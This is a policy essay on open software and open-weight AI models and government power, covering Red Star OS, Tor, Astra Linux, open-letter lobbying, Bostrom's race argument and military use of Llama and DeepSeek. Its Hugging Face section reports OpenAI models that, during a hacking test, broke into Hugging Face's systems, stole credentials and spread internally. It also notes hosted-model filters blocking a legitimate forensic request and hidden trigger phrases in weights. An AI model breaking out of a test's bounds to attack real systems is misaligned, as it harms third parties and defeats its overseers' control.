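North Korea's Red Star OS is the clearest case of a government turning open software against its own citizens. The main account is *Lifting the Fog on Red Star OS*, a December 2015 talk by the German security researchers Grunow and Schiess. They studied version 3, which the state-run Korea Computer Centre probably finished in 2013. The developers built it on Fedora, a free version of Linux, and made it look like Apple's Mac OS X. They also altered the OpenOffice suite and the Firefox browser, and set up Firefox to work only on the country's internal network.

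While examining Red Star's programs, the researchers found functions with names related to watermarking. To see what these did, they plugged in a USB stick containing a Word document. ERNW's *RedStar OS Watermarking* (2015) reports that Red Star wrote 32 bytes into an empty stretch near the start of the file, even though the researchers had not opened it.

These bytes were a watermark made from the serial number of the computer's hard disk, which Red Star encrypts with a key stored in the program. When someone passes a photo to a friend who also uses Red Star, the friend's computer adds a second watermark after the first, so the photo accumulates a list of the machines it has been through. An official who gathers enough copies can work out who started sharing it and who passed it to whom. Red Star marks documents, pictures and videos but not programs, which suggests that its makers were more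 interested in forbidden information than in viruses. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers dig inside North Korea's Linux-based Red Star OS* (2015), the researchers thought the aim was to trace people who distribute South Korean films and television shows.

Red Star also has what looks like a virus scanner. It compares files with a hidden list of patterns and deletes any that match. The researchers ran some of the patterns through Google Translate and suspected that the patterns came from banned documents, but could not confirm it.

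Users would find all this hard to switch off. They can become administrators, but even an administrator cannot read the list of patterns or stop the watermarking process in the ordinary way. If anyone edits one of the protected files, the computer restarts, detects the change, and keeps restarting. The researchers found a way round these defences, but it took several steps in the right order, and they doubted that someone with only Red Star could discover it.

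The researchers also found serious weaknesses in the watermarking. It sometimes failed, including during their demonstration on stage, when it worked only after they opened the file. Every copy of Red Star uses the same key, so anyone who learns another person's disk number can forge a watermark and frame them. The researchers had never been to North Korea and worked from a leaked copy. Their findings don't show how many people use Red Star or whether the police have used it to catch anyone.

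The government later extended the approach to other devices. *Woolim*, a 2016 talk at the 33C3 conference, described a North Korean tablet that runs an altered version of Android. The tablet goes further than marking files by refusing to open media files that lack a digital signature from the government or from the tablet itself.

Red Star fits the middle row of the table fairly well. No Western company would have built these features for North Korea, and Grunow told The Guardian that the government may also have feared back doors in foreign systems. With the source code, its engineers could build surveillance and self-protection into the core of the system. They might have achieved something similar by adding a spy program to pirated copies of Windows, so openness probably made the job easier and the result more thorough, but wasn't essential. Ordinary North Koreans gained little because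 they could not choose what ran on their computers.

### Tor

Tor, which hides who is visiting a website, similarly began as a way to protect government secrets but ended up helping people evade governments. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory devised the method in the mid-1990s. The user's computer wraps each message in layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of volunteer-run computers, usually three. Each one removes a layer and receives only the addresses of the previous and next stops, so no single computer in the chain has the addresses of both the user and the website.

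The Navy could not keep the network for itself, because the operator of any website visited through it would then know that the visitor was an American official. Officials needed other users to hide among, so the developers opened the network and its code to everyone in the early 2000s. A non-profit has run the project since 2006, with much of its funding coming from the US government.

The simple argument for G fails for Tor because it assumes that the government can match and then exceed the public's use of a program. The US government paid for Tor, but its benefit depends on the public using it too, and the public includes drug dealers, dissidents and foreign spies. In slides that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, NSA analysts conceded that they would never be able to unmask all Tor users all the time, although they could identify a small fraction with effort.

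Other governments gained even less from the right to copy the code. China began blocking Tor in 2009, and Russia followed in December 2021, when the project counted about 300,000 daily users there. Tor's developers responded with unlisted entry points and ways to disguise the traffic, and censors have tried to find and block those too. China can run its own copy of Tor, but that doesn't help it read what its citizens send. It can block Tor because it controls the cables and internet companies, and it would control them whether or not Tor was open.

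### The cost of a separate version

Governments that change open software have to keep maintaining what they changed. In the US Department of Defense's *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022), John Sherman, the chief information officer, told the department to look for existing open or government-owned software before buying proprietary products, and to write its own only as a last resort. He also told it to avoid making its own versions of open projects whenever possible. The department would have to maintain those versions itself instead of sharing the work with other users.

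Sherman suggests instead keeping the shared program unchanged and putting secret or novel parts in separate modules. A drone could then run standard Linux and receive fixes from the public while its targeting software stays classified. Koch recommends the same mixture of open and closed parts, provided they are independent enough that a failure in one does not disable the others.

Russia has taken on the work of maintaining a separate version of Linux because it wants independence from American suppliers. Astra Linux, which a Russian company began developing in 2008, is a modified version of Debian, a free Linux system that volunteers maintain. The company added its own access controls, which stop users from opening documents classified above their clearance. Russian regulators have certified Astra Linux for the country's most sensitive secrets. In 2018 Russian media reported that the defence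 ministry planned to replace Windows with it.

When Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russian agencies already had a domestic system, Astra Linux, to move to. Its developer grew quickly and listed its shares in Moscow in 2023. Having Astra strengthened the Russian state, mostly in relation to foreign companies. It did little to change the balance of power between the government and Russian citizens, who can still install ordinary Debian at home.

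A separate version can go badly wrong, as it did with TeleMessage. Signal, an open-source messaging app, encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, but American officials have to preserve messages about official business. TeleMessage, an Israeli company with an American owner, sold an altered version of Signal that sent a copy of every message to an archive. A photograph from a cabinet meeting on 30 April 2025 shows Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, using it.

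Within days a hacker broke into TeleMessage's server, which the hacker told reporters took about 20 minutes. The server held messages in readable form, although the company had advertised encryption all the way to the customer's archive. The stolen data included some users' messages and the contact details of government employees, but not the messages of Waltz or other cabinet members. TeleMessage suspended its services. Reporters later identified more than 60 government users in the data, including Secret Service staff and at least one person at the White House. The break-in did not affect the original Signal.

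The officials' ability, in the argument's sense, never fell below the public's, because they could have installed the ordinary app. But as government officials they had a legal duty to archive their messages, which ordinary users don't have, and this conflicted with the program's purpose. Signal is secure largely because no intermediary keeps a readable copy of messages, and TeleMessage's customers were paying for such a copy. A careful company could have protected the archive far better, but any archive still gives spies a target.

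### Taking the code and controlling the project

A government that copies an open program gains no authority over the original project. Red Star 3 still used parts of Fedora from 2009, while Fedora's developers kept releasing new versions that had none of Red Star's watermarks and that anyone outside North Korea could install.

Even the NSA had to persuade Torvalds and redesign SELinux before it could be added to Linux, and other developers have changed it since. This need for approval limits the influence a government can gain by openly contributing code. A government can add something that other people find useful, but it would struggle to add surveillance, because the maintainers can read its code and reject it.

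A project can also reduce a country's influence without cutting off its access. In October 2024 the maintainers of Linux removed about a dozen Russian developers from the official list of maintainers, citing sanctions. Officials in Moscow talked of setting up their own Linux community. Astra's engineers could still download every new version of Linux, but Russians had less say over what went into it.

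The restraint on governments depends on maintainers noticing what goes into the code. In 2024 a programmer at Microsoft found a back door in XZ Utils, a small compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had done helpful work on the project for more than two years, become a maintainer and then added the back door. Many security specialists suspected a government because the effort took such patience, but nobody has proved it. Sherman had warned American programme managers in 2022 that foreign governments might influence open projects.

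The programmer found the back door before most Linux systems had adopted the affected version, and the other maintainers could remove it because they had the source code. An open-weight AI model gives the public less of this protection, because most outsiders depend on the developer for the next version. A government that controls the developer, through ownership or legal pressure, could therefore shape that version, whereas North Korea could not shape the next version of Fedora.

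## The view that open release guards against concentrated control

Some writers want open models mainly because no supplier can take them away, and they treat the strength of governments as a secondary concern. They argue that if only a few organizations hold capable AI, everyone else will need permission to use it. If many people had copies, they could defend themselves, check developers' claims and leave a supplier who treats them badly.

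### Howard's case against restricted access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote one of the fullest versions of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google, which proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their development.

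He starts from the fact that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to limit the public to a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff still have full access to the model, so they can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to help build a better one, and their lead over their customers grows.

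Howard thinks such rules would do little damage if AI turns out to be only fairly important. But he thinks they would be disastrous if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the case people propose them for. A few companies would then hold an advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them, and could become more powerful than any state.

He also doubts that the restrictions would hold, because anyone who wants power has a reason to steal the weights, bribe an employee or train a rival model. In 2023 he put the cost of training one at about $100 million, which most large companies and most countries could afford. By 2026, however, the full cost of a new leading model had reached billions of dollars, according to Konwinski in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Fewer companies and countries can now afford to build a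 rival, which makes Howard's fear of concentration more plausible but weakens his claim that restrictions are futile.

His remedy is to let everyone have the full models and to regulate what people do with them. Anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and defenders would use AI to find the weak points first. For example, if a model can work out that a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous germ, defenders can learn this from the model too and secure the printers. He says most people are not "Bad Guys" and would use AI to create and to protect.

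The number of well-meaning people matters less when one attacker can do more damage than thousands of them can prevent. Howard admits that securing every DNA printer would be a big job but argues, probably correctly, that policing every computer would be a bigger one. But defenders have to finish securing the printers before the first attacker starts, and once a developer has released a model, nobody can give them more time.

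### Companies, governments and the AI itself

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more suspicious of governments. In *"I support it only if it's open source" should be a more common viewpoint*, Buterin (2025) suggests that people who fear an invention will entrench the rich and powerful should support it only if it is open source. The essay covers technology in general, from life extension to smart cars. Open designs let people in any country use a technology and learn to make it. Outsiders can look for hidden flaws, and the manufacturer cannot switch the product off remotely or make it useless by going bankrupt.

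The usual alternative to open release is to entrust a dangerous technology to responsible gatekeepers, but Buterin doubts that trustworthy ones exist. The Soviet Union, for example, worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague as weapons after signing the treaty that banned them. Buterin adds that national governments will usually control the gatekeepers, and that no powerful body is responsible for ensuring that other countries get equal access.

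The essay gives less support to open AI than its title suggests. Buterin puts superintelligent AI on a very short list of technologies he would not push forward, along with weapons and research that makes germs more dangerous. He thinks that if a technology would let everybody attack everybody else, the right answer may be not to build it.

His point about checking also applies only partly to open-weight models. He says outsiders ideally need to see how the makers arrived at a product as well as the product itself, but most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private. A researcher with the weights can run any test on the model, but without the training data it is very hard to rule out that the developer trained the model to behave differently when it receives a secret phrase.

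Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, blames private companies for concentrating control of AI. In July 2026, he warned of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced AI only by joining one of a handful of secretive companies. His example is a policy that let Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worsen Claude's answers without telling the user when someone seemed to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but it bothers Konwinski that the company thought the decision was its own to make.

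He nevertheless rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a research commons, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give independent scientists large amounts of compute and access to the best models. He compares this to the early internet, which people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed so that anyone could build on it without permission. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because a few companies still came to dominate search, social media and online shopping even though anyone could start a website.

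Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, distrusts the widest range of parties. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, which gives his personal views, he writes that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", whether that party is an AI company, the government or even a well-behaved AI that looks after people as a parent would. He recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap computers instead of IBM's mainframes and got them. But he accepts that AI is moving the other way, into ever larger data centres, because more compute makes it more capable.

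Barak mentions open weights only in passing, as an area where the United States is falling behind. He relies more on checks and balances, and on a habit of asking for evidence when someone invokes a threat to justify taking control. He says the response can be wrong even when the threat is real, as in the McCarthy era, when there were many Soviet spies in America.

If companies are the danger, a government can help by paying for Konwinski's commons. But someone who shares Buterin's view of governments would worry about who controlled that commons.

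Open release also guards better against control by companies than against control by governments. A company that has published its weights cannot cut anyone off from them. A government can download the same weights, and it may also decide what runs on its citizens' computers, as North Korea did with Red Star OS. Open models can stop officials from being the only people with capable AI, although the government would still have the police and larger data centres. For example, a newspaper could use an open model to search thousands of leaked contracts without asking a supplier that also works for the government.

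### The open letters of July 2026

The argument about concentration became a lobbying campaign in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. Reports soon followed that the Trump administration was considering banning Chinese open models.

On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies sent a letter opposing such a ban. They warned that it would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents", according to an article for the Atlantic Council by a lawyer whose venture capital firm invests in AI. They also cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models to power their products.

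Two days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to publish a second letter. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the 25 original signatories, which include Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Mistral. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign, but more than 270 companies and organisations had done so by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text.

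The signatories said that open weights spread the gains from AI by letting many companies compete, and that customers with access to open weights don't have to depend on one provider. They argued that if the most advanced AI is available only through a few closed models, a failure in any one of them would hurt everyone. They also said that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. They conceded that nobody can recall weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace.

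The signatories were asking for protection from a few AI providers, and they showed no hostility to the state. They told the government that it would gain as well, pointing out that the American military and federal agencies already rely on open-source software and promising that open weights would extend American leadership. Palantir, one of the first to sign, is a defence contractor.

The companies also stood to make money. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, describes their motives. Nvidia sells the chips used to run open models, and it may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic look for ways to depend on it less. Replit, which sells programming tools built on other companies' models, wants cheaper models that it can alter. OpenAI may fear that officials will decide which models it can sell. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir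 had already argued that open models running in their customers' own data centres would help control costs, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). The computer scientist Yoav Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), called the whole discussion "extremely opportunistic".

These motives weaken some of the claims more than others. Replit's president told Forlini that Chinese models could put pressure on prices, which all AI buyers would welcome. He has an obvious interest in lower prices, but defenders of openness say it gives customers this bargaining power by letting them switch suppliers. The companies' self-interest is therefore fair evidence that open models make it easier to leave a supplier. It isn't evidence about whether open models are safe, because the signatories would profit from people believing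 so whether or not it was true.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July. He opposed a ban, but he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. Amodei sells closed models, so he has an interest too. The signatories had offered no measurements to prove him wrong, but they could cite an event from two weeks earlier.

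### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. They uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* explains that the models were taking a test of hacking ability and had gone looking for the answers.

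The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted AI to help it work out what they had done. It first sent the material to leading commercial models, Claude Opus and Fable according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The provider's safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The security team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days.

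According to Hugging Face, a monitoring system detected the attack with the help of a language model that the company does not name, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did the forensic work afterwards. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) overstate GLM-5.2's role by saying that Hugging Face used it to detect the attack.

This is still good evidence for a modest version of the self-defence claim. A company under attack needed help quickly, had done nothing wrong, and could not get it from the hosted models it tried. It needed nobody's permission to use GLM-5.2. Hugging Face had a commercial reason to tell the story this way, since it makes its money from open models, and it signed Huang's letter eight days later. But OpenAI, which had no such reason, confirmed that the security team had started its forensic work with its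 own open-source models.

Closed providers could fix much of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But security teams would still need the provider's permission, and a small firm may not think to apply until it is attacked. A vetted team would also have to send its stolen credentials to the provider. Hugging Face avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

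The episode also fits Howard's picture of unequal access, although nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. The attack came from inside a company with full use of its own models, including experimental ones, while the victim had only the filtered services available to the public.

The Hugging Face case cannot settle Amodei's question of whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 would have been just as available to a criminal gang, and one successful investigation does not show how many break-ins such models make possible. Hugging Face also has AI engineers and plenty of chips, which most victims of hackers lack.

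### Bostrom on racing and pausing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that openness makes a monopoly less likely but thinks the drawbacks could be very serious. If developers promptly published their source code and research, everyone would have the same algorithms, and only differences in compute and data would hold anyone back. More developers would be close to the frontier, so no single one could easily keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

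A close race also makes it harder for developers to be careful. Bostrom supposes that making a very advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished. In an invented example, a developer nine months ahead of its least careful rival can do that work and still finish three months ahead. If openness cuts the lead to four months, doing that work would let the rival finish first. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs more slowly than the unsafe one.

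Bostrom doubts Musk and Altman's claim that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same public code may all have the same flaw, and a balance of power among AIs need not be good for people. He points out that competition among humans did not help the other human-like species that once existed. He also worries about technologies that favour attackers. If anyone could cheaply engineer a microbe that ruins the natural environment, somebody would probably release it eventually, and each additional group able to make one would increase the risk.

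Bostrom was unsure whether openness would favour governments. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most compute, which governments can buy and to some extent control. But if the last step to superintelligence is a single clever idea, publishing everything that leads up to it might let a small group get there first. Training costs are now in the billions, so it looks much more likely that compute will decide the outcome, which favours large companies and rich states.

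One reply to Bostrom is that publishing weights reveals less than the openness he had in mind. A company can release a model while keeping its training methods secret, so its rivals learn less about how to build the next one. If it releases only older models, it also keeps most of its lead. The reply is weaker when the open model is nearly as good as the best closed ones, as Kimi K3 was.

Closed companies are racing anyway. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support an international effort to find ways of deliberately slowing AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that they were worried about intense competitive pressure. Keeping their best models closed had evidently not given these companies the room to slow down that Bostrom wanted a leader to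 have. Open models from other developers may still make the pressure worse, because the leader must then persuade more rivals to stop before it can safely do so itself.

Defenders of openness can also point out that a company with a comfortable lead might spend six months on safety, or might use the time to put itself beyond anyone's control. Konwinski thinks many heads of AI companies are thoughtful people, but "good intentions are not a governance system". This is the defenders' best answer, but it does not remove the danger that Bostrom describes. Someone who mainly fears that an advanced AI will escape human control should give Bostrom's argument a lot of weight. Someone who mainly fears what the AI's owners will do has more reason to side with Konwinski.

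### Whether openness loosens the hold of large companies

Other critics doubt that openness does much to reduce concentration. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West grant that outsiders can examine, reuse and extend open models. But they argue that building and selling AI also takes data, labour, software tools, huge amounts of compute and a way to reach customers, and that a few large companies control most of these. They conclude that openness alone does not reduce those companies' power, and that companies can use talk of openness to fend off regulation. Whittaker is not hostile to open software, since she is president of the foundation behind Signal, an open-source messaging app.

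Large companies can also profit from what they give away. David Atkinson, a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, gives these examples in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025). IBM put a billion dollars into Linux to compete with Microsoft, and Google made Android the world's most widely used mobile operating system to compete with Apple. Meta and Google also gave away PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are tools for building AI. Outside researchers got used to these tools, which made it easier for the two companies to put the researchers' ideas into their own products.

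Atkinson says that openness "flops in practice" as a way to upset the incumbents. In 2020 a programmer released Books3, a large collection of books for training language models, hoping it would help small companies compete with large ones. Nearly five years later, a few very rich companies still dominated the market. Between late 2022 and June 2025, Microsoft's value rose from $1.7 trillion to $3.55 trillion, and Meta's rose almost fivefold.

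This shows that open releases have not brought down the big companies, but they may still have had some effect, because nobody knows what the companies would be worth or would charge if every model had stayed closed. Books3 is a particularly weak test, since one free dataset could not make up for a lack of chips. Atkinson is also addressing a narrower question, whether open AI does so much good that it deserves exemptions from laws such as copyright. Someone could agree with him that it doesn't and still think open AI is a useful check on the largest companies.

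Market share is also a poor measure of control. Google dominates Android, but North Korea could still use the public code for its own tablet. Few Android users have the engineers to do the same, so most stay with what Google provides.

Compute is a harder problem, but people who only want to run a model have some choice of supplier. By Atkinson's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 63% of the cloud computing market, which leaves more than a third to other companies. Someone who holds a model's weights can move to one of those companies or buy a server, while someone who relies on a closed model has to accept its maker's terms or switch to a different model. People need a tolerable alternative to protect them from a supplier's whims, but they don't need to be the supplier's equal.

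The objection from Widder, Whittaker and West applies more strongly to the next generation of models. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 without permission because Z.ai had paid to train it and chosen to publish it. If Z.ai and Moonshot stopped publishing, their users would keep the old models and fall further behind each year. Konwinski's commons is meant to fix this by paying for compute as well as openness, but he admits that it would not match the budgets of the largest companies. For now, small users have an alternative mainly because Chinese companies with enough money and chips to compete with the American leaders have been willing to give their models away.

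## How armies and agencies use open AI models

Governments already use open-weight models, but public documents seldom show how much. A research paper shows that somebody tried a model, a tender shows that an office wanted one, and a contract shows that the office paid for it. Officials may still leave the product unused, and armies rarely disclose their staff's daily work. There is therefore good evidence of what governments want from open models, but much less evidence of how they have benefited.

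### ChatBIT

The best-known military adaptation of an open model is ChatBIT, a chatbot that six Chinese researchers built from Meta's Llama. They described it in a June 2024 paper, and *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) brought it to wide attention on 1 November. Two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

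The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer officers' questions. Pomfret and Pang call the model Llama 2, but they date its release to February 2023, when the first Llama came out. If the date is right, the researchers were working with a model more than a year old.

*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another chatbot made from Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures. These count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so a wrong answer that uses the right words can still score well. In one of the researchers' examples, ChatBIT, unlike Vicuna, correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory.

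News reports also said ChatBIT had outperformed models about 90% as capable as GPT-4. The 90% figure comes from Vicuna's developers, who had GPT-4 grade the answers and reported that Vicuna reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, which was then weaker than GPT-4. Nobody outside the project has measured ChatBIT against ChatGPT or GPT-4.

The researchers used 100,000 records to fine-tune a model that Meta had already trained. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that number "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) that developers use to train a model. But fine-tuning takes far less data, and Vicuna was fine-tuned on only about 70,000 conversations. A collection of this size can teach a model the vocabulary and manner of a profession, though it adds little knowledge.

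The researchers did not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service, so the project is evidence only of an experiment. Most of the other Llama projects that Cheung found are also evidence only of experiments. Engineers at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar and raised their score in a simulation by about 25 to 31 percent. Cheung describes Llama as "deployed" for predictive policing in a heading, but he writes in the text that police in the city of Yueqing were still studying it.

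### DeepSeek in the Chinese army and police

The PLA's buyers started asking for Chinese models instead once good ones existed. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a rival to ChatGPT's model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a version better at reasoning, in January 2025. By the end of February, military procurement records showed Chinese companies adopting its technology, according to NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*.

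Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek from a six-month period. The PLA's purchasing site publishes about 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny share of the total. Some led to contracts, mostly with private firms. One of the biggest winners, the Shanxi computer company 100 Trust, has defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan. Reuters also reviewed procurement records but could not verify all the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025).

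McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 procurement request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a practice ground for hacking, where DeepSeek and other models would carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

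Two committees of the US House of Representatives later found a notice dated 10 July with the same two phrases, so it may concern the same project. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises their report. By 2026 the army's buyers were avoiding reliance on one company. In May they asked for comments on a project in which DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models would all have to work on an internal network without internet access. The committees identified no live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

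The switch to Chinese models was also less complete than it looks. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export rules bar from China, to do research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. The first is probably a version of an American model, Meta's Llama, that DeepSeek trained further on answers from R1, since that is DeepSeek's only well-known model of that size.

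There is much better evidence from hacking than from tenders that people working for the Chinese state use DeepSeek. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, says it has obtained scripts and logs that show government-affiliated hackers using the model throughout their operations. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that one group used it to write code that exploits security flaws and another used it to map a company's web domains. TeamT5 also says that such groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, though they might have attacked more anyway.

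The evidence is weaker for intelligence analysis. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA was "likely" using DeepSeek for this purpose because a defence contractor claimed to have supplied a DeepSeek-based tool. Contractors have an obvious incentive to exaggerate such claims.

Some Chinese officers have doubts about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau cite military researchers who complain of unstable results, tests on small samples and overly aggressive choices of target. In one paper, experts at an artillery academy judged R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and recommended the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion parameters. If Cheung and Lau have summarised the paper correctly, some of the people writing about DeepSeek for the PLA don't know its models well.

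Chinese police forces are testing DeepSeek to analyse surveillance video, combine case files and advise officers on the street. Cheung and Lau say that most of these projects are still pilots and that police mainly use the model to draft documents. Their account is plausible, but the book they cite for it came out in 2024, before police could have used DeepSeek's R1 model. If they are right, DeepSeek for now mainly saves Chinese police time on writing, which is still useful because they write so many reports.

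### Llama, gpt-oss and the American government

On 4 November 2024, three days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite its general ban on military uses. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) counted more than a dozen agencies and companies, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta must have started work on the change before the ChatBIT story, since it could hardly line up that many partners over a weekend, even though the timing makes the announcement look like a response to critics.

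*Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen* (Clegg, 2024) made Meta's case that responsible use of open models would promote security and help the United States lead in AI. Lockheed Martin (2024) had already built Llama into an on-premises tool that its staff use to work through large document collections. The contractor Scale AI went further and fine-tuned a version, Defense Llama, on military doctrine and the laws of war. When The Intercept showed weapons experts an answer about airstrikes from Scale's advertisement, they called the advice worthless.

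OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The smaller one can run on a good laptop. EdgeRunner AI, a start-up that makes assistants for soldiers who have no internet connection, fine-tuned the smaller model on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. In October 2025 its engineers reported that the result matched or beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, on most of their military tests. They wrote the tests themselves, so the result needs an outside check. The company said that the US Army and Air Force would try the model, which makes it closer to military use than ChatBIT but still far from routine use.

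American soldiers and officials mostly use closed models. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI portal, in its first five months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The portal offers Google's Gemini and, since August, ChatGPT, as Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports.

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, has made agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Most of them are known for closed models or cloud services. Nvidia's agreement is for its open Nemotron models, which the military can inspect and modify, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Reflection AI, a start-up that promises open models, had not released one when it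 signed.

The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. It had recently broken with Anthropic over limits on military use, and staff were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools. Open models reduce this dependence because the military can keep a copy, but it chose to deal mainly with several closed suppliers. A customer that large can negotiate for much of what openness offers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military.

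Open models have a clearer advantage on a ship or in a trench with no connection to a data centre. According to ExecutiveGov, OpenAI said its closed models would be available on classified networks only through the cloud and would not run on devices in the field, partly because of concerns about autonomous weapons. But anyone can install gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, on such a device.

### National models in Singapore, France and Switzerland

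Civilian governments give similar reasons for choosing open models. Officials want to keep citizens' records on computers they control, to adapt a model to local languages and rules, and to know that no foreign company can withdraw it. Governments vary widely in how much of the work they do themselves.

Singapore mostly builds on models that others have developed. AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023. These were small models meant to handle languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese better than Western models did. For later versions, the programme further trained Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on text from the region, and in November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. Starting with finished models saved Singapore most of the cost, and the move to Qwen showed that the programme can change suppliers.

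France's central digital office used open models from Meta and the French company Mistral to build Albert, an assistant for civil servants that looks up administrative rules and drafts replies to the public. The office runs the models on infrastructure the state trusts, so officials can ask about someone's benefits without sending the details to an American company.

Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and published the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. Outsiders can therefore check how Apertus was made, which they can't do for Llama or Qwen. Apertus was competitive with other fully open models but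 well behind the best closed ones.

South Korea's government had trouble defining what counts as a country's own model when it ran a contest to build national models from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's entry used an image-reading component whose weights came from Qwen. The contest was meant to make the country independent of foreign developers, and a borrowed component would have kept some of that dependence, though Naver could reasonably say that nearly everyone in the industry borrows parts.

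### How an agency makes a public model its own

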